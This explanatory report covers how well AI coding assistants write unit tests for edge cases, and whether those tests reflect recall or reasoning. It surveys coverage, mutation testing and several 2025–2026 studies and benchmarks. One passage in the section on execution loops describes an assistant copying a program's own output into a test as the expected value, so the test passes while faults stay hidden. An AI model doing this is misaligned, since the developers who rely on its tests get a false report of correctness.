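# Can AI coding assistants write unit tests that catch hard edge cases, and do such tests show reasoning or recall?

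## What do edge case, good test, recall and reasoning mean here?

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code, usually a single function, on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers collect these tests in suites and rerun them whenever the code changes, so that they find new faults early. AI coding assistants, which run on large language models, now write unit tests too, and some of their tests catch faults that people missed. One question is how well they do this on difficult inputs. A harder question is where the tests come from. When a model writes a test that only a careful programmer would think of, it may have worked out what the code should do or reproduced a test that somebody published years ago.

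### Inputs, oracles and edge cases

Every test needs an input and an oracle, which specifies the correct result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, illustrates the difference with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. Anyone can pick 1900 as an input, but to judge the output, the tester has to know that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, working out the right answers by hand takes a lot of work.

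Researchers sometimes produce a test's inputs and its oracle, or expected result, separately. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) kept the inputs of model-written tests and had the model write new oracles from the plain-language task description, so that faults in the code would not affect the expected results.

An edge case is a legal but unusual input on which code that otherwise works may fail, such as an empty list or a value exactly at a limit. For the leap-year function, 1900 and 2000 are edge cases and 2023 is not. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives the example of a fully connected graph, in which every point links to every other, for a program that handles networks. The input must be legal because a crash on an input that the specification excludes does not show that the program is wrong.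 A legal input on which a program gives a wrong result, crashes or runs too long is a counterexample to that program.

### Coverage and mutation score

Here is the leap-year function in Python, where `%` gives the remainder of a division.

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a test suite executes. The body of this function has five lines, and its two `if` statements have two outcomes each, for a total of four branches. A suite that tests only 2023 and 2024 runs three lines and takes two branches, so it has 60% line coverage and 50% branch coverage. Adding 1900 and 2000 brings both to 100%.

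Line and branch coverage can differ. *Branch coverage measurement*, a page in the manual for the Python tool coverage.py, shows a small function in which an `if` guards a single line. One call with the condition true runs every line but takes only one of the two branches.

Coverage measures only which code ran. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* that a test with a wrong oracle can add to coverage even when it fails. They also note that ordinary inputs can reach the same line coverage as boundary values when both run the same statements.

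Mutation score is a stricter measure. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and each faulty copy is called a mutant. The score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. For example, a tool might make four mutants of the function above. The first returns `False` for years divisible by 400, and the second returns `True` for the other century years. The third has `!=` in place of `==` in the last line, and the fourth divides by 2 there instead of 4. The suite with 2023 and 2024 detects only the mutant with `!=`, so it scores 25%. With 1900 and 2000 added, the suite detects three of the four and scores 75%, even though its coverage is already perfect. The surviving mutant wrongly reports 2022, which is not an edge case, as a leap year.

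Even carefully built test suites fall short of 100% coverage and a 100% mutation score. The suites in *A Systematic Methodology* contained ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases per problem. They reached 96.7% line coverage, 94.8% branch coverage and an 86.1% mutation score. Part of this gap is unavoidable because no valid input reaches some lines and some mutants behave exactly like the original program.

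Both scores also use the given program as the standard for correct behavior. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) traces this practice to older test generators, whose makers assumed that the input code had no bugs. Under that assumption, tests can't be judged by whether they find real bugs, only by a proxy.

### What makes a test good

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that must return a sorted version of a list and leave the original list unchanged. A test that checks only the returned list can run every line of the function and still pass when the function changes the original. A test can also be too strict. If it requires one particular order among tied items, it will reject programs that the requirement allows.

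They therefore recommend judging a suite on two pools of programs, one correct and one faulty, with two rates:

- RejectLegal = correct programs that the suite rejects ÷ all correct programs in the pool
- DetectFault = faulty programs that the suite rejects ÷ all faulty programs in the pool

Here, a good test keeps RejectLegal at or near zero and raises DetectFault. A suite that rejects everything gets a perfect DetectFault, so neither number means much alone. Both also depend on someone having sorted the programs into the right pools, and only the specification determines which pool is right.

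### How a model comes to write code

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. Developers first pretrain the model on trillions of tokens, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. A good deal of that text is code. According to Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, 4.5% of the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Meta's LLaMA-1 came from the code-hosting site GitHub. Code made up about 17% of the 15 trillion or more tokens used for LLaMA-3, and 87% of the 2 trillion used for DeepSeek-Coder, a model for programming. Developers then fine-tune the model on worked examples, and many add reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. When the output is code, the reward can be computed automatically. In one of their own training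 runs, Maveli and colleagues gave a program 1.0 for exactly the right output, 0.3 for running cleanly with a wrong output, and at most 0.1 for crashing or failing to compile. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing was added to the training data. If a problem appeared before that date, the data may contain it or its solution, which researchers call contamination. The data cannot contain a problem that first appeared after the cutoff, but it may contain an older one much like it.

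A model that answers once writes its tests in a single pass, without finding out whether they run. An assistant that can execute code works in a loop, writing a test, running it, reading the error message or coverage figures, and revising. This repairs missing imports and broken syntax well enough, but a failed check is harder to interpret because, as Liang and colleagues explain, the mistake may lie in the test, the program, the environment or the reading of the requirement. If the assistant responds by copying the program's own output into the test as the expected value, the test passes and any fault in the program stays hidden. The loop also complicates the question of recall, because an expected value may come from running code rather than from memory or reasoning.

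### Recitation, retrieval and synthesis

Maveli and colleagues distinguish three things that may be happening when a model writes out Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes through a network.

Recitation is the replay of a stored piece of text, nearly word for word. The output is correct because the stored text was correct, and recitation fails when no such text exists. Bare answers to puzzles are one of the plainest cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) tested three inexpensive models on 992 problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles. The models sometimes gave a number when the task called for a program to compute it. Among the first hundred problems, 44.3% of those numbers matched the published answers, compared with 0.1% from problem 401 on. The models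 could have worked out a few of the easier early answers without code, but that would hardly explain such a steep drop.

Retrieval means rebuilding a known algorithm from what the model learned, not necessarily in the same wording as any text in the training data. For example, a model can write Dijkstra's algorithm in a programming language or coding style even if its training data didn't include that exact program in that form. Retrieval gets worse as the form of the task becomes less familiar. Maveli and colleagues found that success rates fell by more than ten percentage points when the same network was given as a matrix instead of a list of links.

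Synthesis means deriving a solution from the problem statement when no stored solution fits. It can fail simply because the problem is new and hard.

In this report, "recall" covers both recitation and retrieval. "Reasoning" means synthesis, judged by behaviour, in which the model produces a correct solution that it could not have reached by rebuilding a known one. Whether the model has any inner experience while doing this is a separate question that does not affect the report's findings.

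Recall and reasoning can overlap. A new algorithm usually contains old parts, such as a sorting step, and a model that derives the whole may well retrieve those parts. Retrieval isn't a defect, since a programmer who asks for Dijkstra's algorithm wants the known one.

Models can go wrong when a task resembles a famous one but differs in a detail that matters. *MAS-Algorithm* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating models for algorithmic problems, reports that one model read a string of zeros and ones as a binary number when the task meant a decimal one. It also lists solutions that forced a task into an unrelated classic template. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment in which the prompt swapped the meanings of two built-in Python functions. The models preferred the usual continuation, which was wrong after the swap.

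### One function, two specifications

A twin problem is a known problem altered so that the well-known answer is wrong. Interval merging, a convenient small example, takes a list of intervals, each with a start and a later end, and joins those that overlap.

```python
def merge(intervals):
    result = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if result and start <= result[-1][1]:
            result[-1][1] = max(result[-1][1], end)
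        else:
            result.append([start, end])
    return result
```

The function sorts the intervals by their starts and goes through them in order. If an interval starts no later than the end of the last one in the result, the function extends that last interval. Otherwise it adds a new one. Given [1,2] and [2,3], it returns [1,3], because the second interval starts where the first ends.

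This is the standard behaviour, and it is widely documented online. Halfrost's *Merge Intervals* reproduces the wording of the exercise on LeetCode, a site of practice problems for programming interviews, where [1,4] and [4,5] count as overlapping and merge into [1,5]. PrepInsta's *Merge Intervals* uses the pair above, and InterviewBit's *Merge Intervals (With Solution)* gives Python code with an equivalent comparison. CodePath's study guide even provides ready-made test inputs and outputs for the problem, including the touching pair.

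In the twin, touching intervals must stay separate, so [1,2] and [2,3] must come back unchanged. The twin's correct program differs from the textbook one only in using `<` in place of `<=`. Pitest, a mutation-testing tool for Java, makes this kind of change by default. Someone using Pitest to test the textbook program would therefore see the twin's correct solution treated as a planted fault.

The twin rule is also realistic, since Boost, a widely used collection of C++ libraries, offers both behaviours. Faulhaber explains in *Boost.Icl* that one type of container joins intervals "on overlap or touch" and another joins them only on overlap. Boost.Icl grew out of hospital software for billing and therapy scheduling, and the second type can preserve month borders that the first would erase. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes more generally that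 one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

Now ask a model for a test of the twin. From recall, it would write this:

```python
assert merge([[1, 2], [2, 3]]) == [[1, 3]]
```

The specification requires this:

```python
assert merge([[1, 2], [2, 3]]) == [[1, 2], [2, 3]]
```

The table sets both beside an ordinary test, which merges [1,3], [2,6], [8,10] and [15,18] and expects [1,6], [8,10] and [15,18].

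| Test | Textbook program | Twin program |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | passes | passes |
| Touching pair, expects [1,3] | passes | fails |
| Touching pair, expects [1,2] and [2,3] | fails | passes |

The ordinary test runs every line and takes every branch of either program, but it gives the same result for both. The two touching-pair tests can distinguish the programs, and they look equally good. Each is short and legal, and tests the boundary directly. The tutorial site AlgoMaster warns that touching endpoints often cause off-by-one bugs, so a reviewer would probably credit either test with care about edge cases.

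Coverage and mutation detection, the usual scores, do not distinguish the two tests. The tests share an input, so they have identical coverage on any given program, and each detects the one-character mutant of the program it was written for. Which test is correct depends on the specification. If touching intervals should merge, the recalled test has a RejectLegal of 0 and a DetectFault of 1 on this pair of programs. Under the twin's rule, the same test has a RejectLegal of 1 and a DetectFault of 0, the worst possible result. Mughal and Bilal note more generally that one assertion may encode a written specification while another with the same syntax encodes only the model's guess.

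The correct test for the twin would not establish reasoning either, because a model could have derived the expected result from the specification or recalled a different published convention, and the assertion would be the same. Another LeetCode exercise, which asks for the fewest intervals to remove so that none overlap, treats this same pair as non-overlapping. *Final Exam Review Session Part 1*, a Stanford handout by Su, reprints that rule.

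Maveli and colleagues concede that outward behaviour alone cannot fully separate retrieval from synthesis. They say that two methods could: tracing which training examples caused a given output, or finding tasks on which a retrieved program and a synthesised one would behave differently. Twin problems are meant to be such tasks. The interval twin is weak because both of its answers are already in print. A stronger twin would need a rule that nobody had published before the model's training cutoff.

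## How well do generated unit tests reach edge cases in everyday code?

Most of the code that programmers give to an assistant is nothing like a twin problem. It validates arguments, loops over records and handles errors, and its edge cases are ordinary ones, such as a missing value, an empty list, or a negative number where the programmer expected a positive one. Shi and colleagues measured how often generated tests try such inputs, using a scoring method (BlindSpotEval) and a collection of Java functions (ObligBench) that they built for the purpose.

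### How BlindSpotEval works

The functions come from The Stack v2, a large corpus of source code. Shi and colleagues selected those in the top 5% on either of two standard complexity measures. One counts the independent paths through the code, and the other also penalises nesting. This gave 895 complex functions, typically about 35 lines long with nine branch conditions. They added 700 simple functions, typically three lines long with no branches. They searched the original repositories for tests of the complex functions and found none, so a model is less likely to be repeating a published test. But the functions themselves are public, and the models may well have been trained on them.

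Four models wrote tests for the complex functions: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini-3.6-flash and Gemma-4-31B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B. The Qwen model dates from 2025, and newer generations of GPT and Gemini were out by the end of 2026, so the tested models are somewhat behind the best available.

Each model used four prompting strategies. With zero-shot prompting, it wrote a test file straight from the code. With intention-planning, it first listed the behaviour, inputs, branches and exceptions to test, and then wrote the file. Mutation-feedback added one round in which the model received the mutants its tests had missed and revised the tests. The fourth strategy used Panta, an existing tool that analyses the paths through the code and prompts the model to write tests for the neglected ones. Running four models with four strategies on 895 functions produced 14,320 test files.

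BlindSpotEval has separate measures for a test's inputs, the paths it exercises and its assertions.

Boundary-value adequacy (BVA) concerns the inputs. A script reads the function and lists the values that the tests should try for each parameter. An object gets `null`, Java's marker for a missing value, and a string or collection also gets an empty one. A number gets zero and a negative value, and a boolean gets both true and false. If the code compares a number with a constant, as in `n < 5`, the list gains a value below 5, 5 itself and a value above it. The score of a test file is the average over the parameters that have such a list:

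BVA = (1 ÷ number of parameters) × sum of (values tried ÷ values listed)

Suppose a function `f(s, n)` takes a string and an integer, and compares the integer with 5. The list has two values for `s` (null and empty) and five for `n` (zero, negative, below 5, at 5, above 5). Tests that call `f("", 4)` and `f("abc", 6)` cover one of the two values for `s` (empty) and two of the five for `n` (below 5 and above 5), so the BVA is (0.5 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.45.

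The script measures control-flow adequacy with mutants, each of which changes one construct in the code. For every `if`, it makes one copy of the function in which the condition is always true and another in which it is always false, and the tests earn half a point for each copy they detect. It also empties each `catch` block (the code that handles an exception, Java's term for a run-time error) and each `default` branch (what runs when no listed case applies), and deletes each statement that raises an exception. The tests earn one point for each of these changes they detect. The score is again an average.

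Oracle strength measures how well the tests' assertions detect wrong behavior. The script alters what the function returns, for instance by adding one to a number, or changes the type of exception it raises. A change counts as detected only if the test's own checks catch it, so an accidental crash doesn't count. The measure excludes statements that the tests never reach, so a test file can ignore every unusual path and still score well.

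### What the generated tests miss

Of the 14,320 files, 10.0% did not compile, and 9.7% compiled but then crashed, hung or failed an assertion. Another 7.5% were placeholders from Panta, containing one assertion that is always true, and 0.7% fitted no category. That left 72.1% to score. Qwen3-Coder accounted for much of the loss, with 65.3% of its files unusable, compared with 13.4% for GPT-5.4, 15.3% for Gemini and 17.5% for Gemma. Without Qwen3-Coder, the share of unusable files falls from 27.9% to 15.4%.

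In 623 files, about 4% of the total, an assertion expected something that the function does not return. Shi and colleagues count these as wrong oracles because they assume every function is correct. If a function has a bug, though, such a failure might be what a programmer wants from a test.

In the files that ran, the tests used null as an input in only 34.8% of the cases where the list called for it. The figures were 23.8% for negative numbers and 38.8% for empty strings and collections, while true and false were each above 93%. This gap is large because the three weak categories make up about three quarters of all the listed values.

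Shi and colleagues suggest that models struggle to reason about boundaries that the code does not spell out. But habit is at least as plausible an explanation, given their breakdown by strategy.

The models may write tests for ordinary inputs unless a prompt directs them to other inputs. The table gives percentages for three of the models and omits Qwen3-Coder because so few of its files ran.

| Model and measure | Zero-shot | Planning | Mutation-feedback | Panta |
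|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, null inputs | 33 | 66 | 69 | 26 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash, null inputs | 31 | 62 | 66 | 32 |
| Gemma-4-31B, null inputs | 22 | 33 | 34 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4, `if` conditions | 72 | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash, `if` conditions | 59 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| Gemma-4-31B, `if` conditions | 22 | 58 | 60 | 55 |

Asking GPT-5.4 or Gemini to plan before writing tests doubled their coverage of null, although the plan gave them no new information about the function. A model that could not infer why null matters would be unlikely to gain that much. With planning, however, GPT-5.4's score on `if` conditions fell from 72 to 63. The comparison is somewhat rough because each score covers only the files that ran, and these differ between strategies.

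The 34.8% also shouldn't be read as a plain failure rate, because an edge case has to be a legal input and the lists don't account for that. Every object parameter gets a null entry, even if the function's author never meant it to accept null, and a programmer might reasonably skip that test. The script also couldn't work out the value of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests, so it may have missed some boundary values that the tests did try.

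Control-flow adequacy was lowest for exception handlers, at 0.100, followed by default branches at 0.312. The other constructs scored between 0.44 and 0.52. To reach a handler, a test often has to make something else fail first, such as a file or a network connection, and few generated tests do this. Part of the low score may also come from handlers that only write a message to a log, because emptying one changes nothing that an ordinary test would check.

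On the same files, `if` conditions scored about 0.93 with the mutation tool Pitest but 0.448 on control-flow adequacy. Much of that difference is probably due to the scoring. A condition counts towards the Pitest figure if the tests detect any one mutant there, but it gets full marks for control-flow adequacy only if they detect both the copy of the code where the condition is always true and the copy where it is always false. So a test suite can earn a high mutation score while checking only one side of many decisions.

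The tests' assertions were better than their inputs. Oracle strength averaged 0.842 for return values and 0.625 for exceptions, where a test that accepts any exception will miss a change of type. The clearest weakness was in checking returned objects. When the script replaced a returned object with one of the same type built from default values, the tests caught the change in only 53 of 163 cases. Many of them evidently checked only that an object was returned.

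Shi and colleagues ran only GPT-5.4 and Gemma on the 700 simple functions. Negative and empty inputs were again among the least covered, so complexity alone does not explain the gap. The simple functions provide little evidence about other kinds of edge case, because they contain no exception handlers and only 74 parameters that could be null, and the `else if` results are based on fewer than thirty cases. Shi and colleagues liken the pattern to the "happy-path bias" known from human testers, who also favour normal inputs. But they had no human-written tests of these functions to score, so we cannot tell from the study whether a programmer would have done better.

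### Do coverage and mutation scores track real bugs?

BlindSpotEval counts omissions, but an omission matters only if it leaves a bug undetected. Most evaluations of generated tests report coverage or mutation scores instead. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen checked whether these scores correlate with catching real bugs.

The study took 318 faulty methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects that keeps both the buggy and the repaired version of each program. Eleven models wrote tests, two of them both with and without a reasoning mode, which makes 13 settings. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all date from 2025, so they are well over a year old as of late 2026. For each method, each setting produced one suite from the buggy version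 and one from the repaired version, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. A suite catches a bug if at least one of its tests passes on the repaired version and fails on the buggy one.

A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen calculated it in several ways. To compare models, they represented each setting by a single point made up of its average score and the share of bugs it caught. Within each model, they repeatedly drew 100 random methods with the model's test suites for them, and checked whether the suites in higher-scoring draws also caught more bugs. They also pooled the draws from all the models.

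| Comparison | Branch coverage and bugs caught | Raw mutation score and bugs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Across models, tests written from repaired code | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| All models pooled, repaired code | 0.385 | 0.475 |
| Within one model, repaired code | typically below 0.2 | weak |
| Tests written from buggy code | weak in every comparison | not applicable |

The raw mutation score counts every mutant in the method. A normalised version, which counts only mutants on lines that the tests run, gave a correlation of 0.493 across models. With so few data points, that figure is too uncertain to rely on. The correlation for statement coverage was 0.617, well below that for branch coverage.

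Both correlations of 0.86 are strong, but they are based on only 13 data points, some of which are the same model in two modes. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for either correlation runs from about 0.59 to 0.96. General ability could also produce the pattern. A more capable model writes tests that run more branches and also writes better assertions, so its coverage and the number of bugs it catches both rise even if neither causes the other.

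The weak result within one model comes from draws that differ mainly in which methods they contain. It means that the model is not much more likely to catch bugs in the methods it covers well than in others. It does not show that adding coverage to a particular suite is useless.

With buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection in every comparison. A model that reads faulty code may mistake the fault for intended behaviour. One model, for example, asserted that two pieces of text with the same content were unequal. Such a test adds to coverage by running the faulty line, but it passes with the bug present and would fail if the bug were fixed. Mutation scores do not apply here because mutation testing starts from tests that pass, and a test that exposes the bug fails.

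Older research gave more reason to doubt both scores. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests of five large Java programs and used mutants to stand in for bugs. Coverage and detection mostly rose together, but the correlation dropped to low or moderate when they compared suites with the same number of tests. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. A bigger suite covers more code and detects more mutants because it has more tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to find untested code but is a poor target.

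In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result on C and Java programs. Once they held suite size fixed, every correlation between mutation score and real bug detection was weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so most of the score is noise for any given bug. But the suites with the very highest mutation scores did catch significantly more bugs than random suites of the same size, so killing more mutants can improve a suite even where the score is a poor predictor. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) later proposed a way to assess how well a set of test goals represents a particular fault.

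Zhao, Zhou and Cohen give several reasons why their results differ from those of earlier studies. The earlier researchers built suites by drawing a set number of tests from a pool for the whole project, which ties a suite's size to its other properties. A model writes its suite for one method, and the number of tests depends more on what that method needs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen found that size was only weakly related to mutation score or bugs caught. They also point out that a model takes both its inputs and its expected results from the code in the prompt, while people often work from what the program is meant to do. Finally, the earlier studies did not compare models.

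The last of these reasons probably explains the most. In the pooled and within-model comparisons, which are closest to what the earlier researchers did, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen also found mostly weak correlations. The contrast between human and machine authors is also less clear than it looks. For eight of the nine programs that Papadakis and colleagues studied, tests from automatic tools outnumbered the developers' own, and analysing the two kinds separately made little difference. Average branch coverage on trusted code is useful for choosing between models, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular suite will catch a bug.

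### Feeding surviving mutants back to the model

A mutant that survives can be more useful than the score, because it shows the model something specific that its tests fail to notice. The leap-year function from the previous section gives a small example. The suite with 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 missed the mutant that divides by 2 instead of 4 in the last line. A tool can show the model the original line and the altered one, and ask for a test that passes on the first and fails on the second. The model then needs an even year that is not divisible by 4:

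```python
assert is_leap_year(2022) == False
```

Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, turned this into a contest between two roles, both played by the same language model. Their system, AdverTest, works as follows:

1. One role writes tests for a method. The system compiles and runs them, and repairs or discards those that do not work.
2. The other role writes at least 50 mutants, each with a single changed line.
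3. The system runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant survives if it causes no new test failures.
4. For each survivor, the test writer receives a description of the change and writes a test to expose it.
5. The mutant writer looks for lines that no test runs and lines where mutants survived, and plants new mutants there.

The cycle then repeats for a few turns, and the test writer always moves last.

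AdverTest, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, caught 66.63% of 200 bugs from Defects4J. HITS, another system based on language models, caught 61.38% with the same model, and EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests without a language model, caught 44.36%. EvoSuite had the highest coverage of the three, which is consistent with the doubts about coverage above. With a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, AdverTest's lead over HITS was much larger, at 57.05% to 33.93%. Both models date from 2025.

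Chang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which ones help, and ran each version on 50 of the bugs with GPT-OSS-120B.

| Version | Bugs caught | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 54% | 88% |
| Mutants from a rule-based tool | 46% | 86% |
| Model learns that mutants survived, but not which | 40% | 78% |
| Model sees only the lines its tests missed | 34% | 80% |
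| No feedback | 26% | 69% |

Each of the 50 bugs is worth two percentage points, so the advantage of model-written mutants over rule-based ones is four bugs, which could be luck. The gap between the full system and coverage feedback alone is ten bugs, which is better evidence that the details of a surviving mutant give the model useful information that a list of missed lines does not.

One of the bugs, in the charting library JFreeChart, shows how this can lead to an edge case. A method that arranges blocks inside a container crashed when the left block was wider than the container. Ordinary layouts run the faulty line without crashing. AdverTest's first tests missed the bug, as did all four tools in the comparison. Then two mutants survived, including one that replaced a call to `Math.max` with `Math.min`. The model identified that only a very narrow container would reveal the difference,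 and wrote a test with one.

AdverTest had a lot of help, though, because it and its rivals all wrote their tests from the repaired code, where the repair had added the `Math.max` call. By altering that call, the mutant writer in effect recreated the old bug and showed it to the test writer. Code that still contains the bug has no such line to alter. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that for most bugs no mutant changes the repaired lines. Even so, their detection rates measure how well the tests would guard correct code against later mistakes, not how many bugs the system would find in code that is already wrong.

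A smaller trial in Python used 12 bugs reported after the model's training cutoff. AdverTest caught seven of them, and 11 after Chang and colleagues added mutants to lines that the tests ran but that had no mutants before. They noticed this gap while adapting the system to Python, so the higher figure needs to be confirmed on new bugs.

Meta has used surviving mutants in its own products. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called ACH, which ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. ACH has three main prompts. It uses the first to give the model a past privacy bug and have it write a similar fault into another piece of code. If the existing tests miss the fault, ACH uses the second to have the model judge whether the altered code really behaves differently. It uses the third to have the model write a test that passes on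 the original code and fails on the altered version.

The middle step matters because no test can expose a mutant that behaves exactly like the original. At first, the model recognised only 47% of such mutants. Many of them differed from the original only in a comment, sometimes one describing a bug that was not there. Once the team stripped out added comments and discarded identical copies, the figure rose to 96%.

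Between October and December 2024, ACH processed 10,795 classes (units of code) from Meta's apps and devices and produced 571 tests. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded almost half. Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73%, though they thought only about 36% related to privacy. Their comments suggest that they often accepted a test because it covered a tricky corner case. Acceptance varied by team, from 56% at WhatsApp to 90% at Messenger. The reviews are evidence that experienced people found the tests useful, but the faults the tests caught were ones the model had invented.

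*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on real bugs from a later system, which tests code changes before they go live. A model reads a change along with its title and summary, and lists what could go wrong in implementing it. It turns those risks into mutants of the old code and writes tests to detect them. The system then runs the tests on the new code. A test that passed on the old version but fails on the new one may have caught a bug.

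This method produced a possible catch for 7.9% of the changes, against 1.6% for ACH, which generates tests without any information about the change. A possible catch is a failing test, which shows only that the behaviour changed, and the programmer may have wanted that. Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 of the failures. The engineers confirmed eight as real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. They needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, which makes a success rate of one in five more acceptable.

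## Can a model find the input that breaks a subtly wrong program?

Meta's engineers had to decide whether each failing test had caught a bug. Programming contests leave less room for doubt, because each problem specifies exactly which inputs are legal, what a program must print for each one, and how much time and memory it may use. Contestants send their programs to an online judge, a site that runs them on hidden official tests and accepts those that pass. Some accepted programs are still wrong. On some sites, including Codeforces and the Chinese Universal Online Judge (UOJ), users can prove this by hacking, which means submitting a legal input that breaks another person's program.

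### How a judge checks a counterexample

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, describe how UOJ checks a hack:

1. A validator, a small program written for that problem, checks that the input obeys every rule in the problem statement.
2. The judge runs a trusted reference solution on the input to get the right answer.
3. The judge runs the targeted program on the same input and compares the two outputs. If the problem allows several right answers, another program, the checker, decides whether the output is one of them.

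The hack succeeds if the target prints a wrong answer, crashes or exceeds a limit. The attacker supplies only the input, and the reference solution provides the correct answer. A model can therefore succeed without working out the correct answer itself.

He, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HardTestGen*, give a small example from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Squares of different heights stand in a row. A player starts on any square and keeps stepping right as long as the next square is no higher than the current one. The program must find the largest possible number of steps. Here is one attempt in Python:

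```python
def longest_descent(heights):
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(heights)):
        j = i
        while j + 1 < len(heights) and heights[j + 1] <= heights[j]:
            j += 1
        best = max(best, j - i)
    return best
```

This function always returns the right answer. On random heights it is also fast, because most descents end after a step or two. But if 100,000 heights fall all the way from left to right, the inner loop takes 99,999 steps from the first square, 99,998 from the next, and so on, for a total of about five billion. The judge stops the program long before it finishes. Three lines are enough to print such an input:

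```python
n = 100_000
print(n)
print(*range(n, 0, -1))
```

Models usually answer hacking tasks with a short program that prints the input, because they could not reliably write out 100,000 numbers themselves.

Breaking one given program is a different task from building a test suite that rejects every wrong program. An attacker can read the program and look for its mistake, but a suite has to catch mistakes in programs that nobody has written yet, without rejecting correct ones.

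### Early results on breaking a given program

In 2025, models were poor at finding inputs that break subtly wrong programs. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) built REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs from Codeforces contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. They started with 647 problems and removed 152 that needed a special grader, for instance because they allowed several right answers, and 92 that were too easy. For each of the remaining 403 problems, they picked one program that gave wrong answers, strongly preferring programs that had passed the official tests before a user submitted an input that broke them.

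They then removed 58 programs that were easy to break by luck. These failed within a minute on random inputs from a generator written by a model that saw only the problem statement. They also removed 21 programs with deliberate traps, which made the program fail only on one unlikely number. Half of the remaining programs had passed at least 17 tests before failing.

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke 8.6% of the wrong programs from a plain prompt and 8.9% when the prompt included worked examples. Letting it run code did not help. Even when it could see a correct solution, it broke 9.3%. Yet, judging by its contest rating, it could solve 48.7% of the problems from scratch. Sinha and colleagues concluded that finding the flaw in a wrong solution can be harder for a model than solving the problem.

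The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the 48.7% is an estimate from ratings and the filtering had removed the programs that were easiest to break. But even if o3-mini had broken all 58 programs that failed on random inputs, it would have scored only about 23%.

Models scored higher on TestCase-Eval, another benchmark from the same year. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) reports 43.8% for the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and 36.5% for GPT-4.1. The choice of programs probably explains much of the difference from REFUTE. Qwen3-32B scored 52.2% on programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% on programs that ran too long. Human experts scored well above all the models.

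### UOJ-Bench

The faults that matter most in practice are those that the official tests miss, and REFUTE contains few of them. Xu and colleagues counted 42 among its 324 programs. Their own benchmark, UOJ-Bench, published in June 2026, has many more because UOJ keeps a public record of over 2,000 successful hacks. The easy split of its hacking task contains 479 programs that scored at least 60 out of 100 but failed some of the standard tests. The hard split contains 1,046 programs that passed all the standard tests and failed only when another user found a counterexample. Nearly a third of the hard programs fail by running too long, a fault that REFUTE excludes.

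The prompt tells the model that the program is faulty and asks for Python code that prints a legal input that makes the program fail. With one attempt per program, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest in the main results, with 61.38% on the easy split and 44.17% on the hard one. GPT-5 reached 51.77% and 38.15%. In an appendix, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting did better still. Its results by type of failure work out to 58.6% on the hard split, so Xu and colleagues' statement that the strongest models miss more than half of these faults does not hold for every model they tested.

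They also had the models solve the underlying problems. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved and the percentage of hard-split programs they broke, by problem difficulty.

| Problem difficulty | Gemini 3 Pro: solved | Gemini 3 Pro: broken | GPT-5.2: solved | GPT-5.2: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94 | 88 | 89 | 88 |
| Medium | 80 | 63 | 77 | 76 |
| Hard | 47 | 45 | 51 | 56 |
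| Hardest | 19 | 31 | 27 | 51 |

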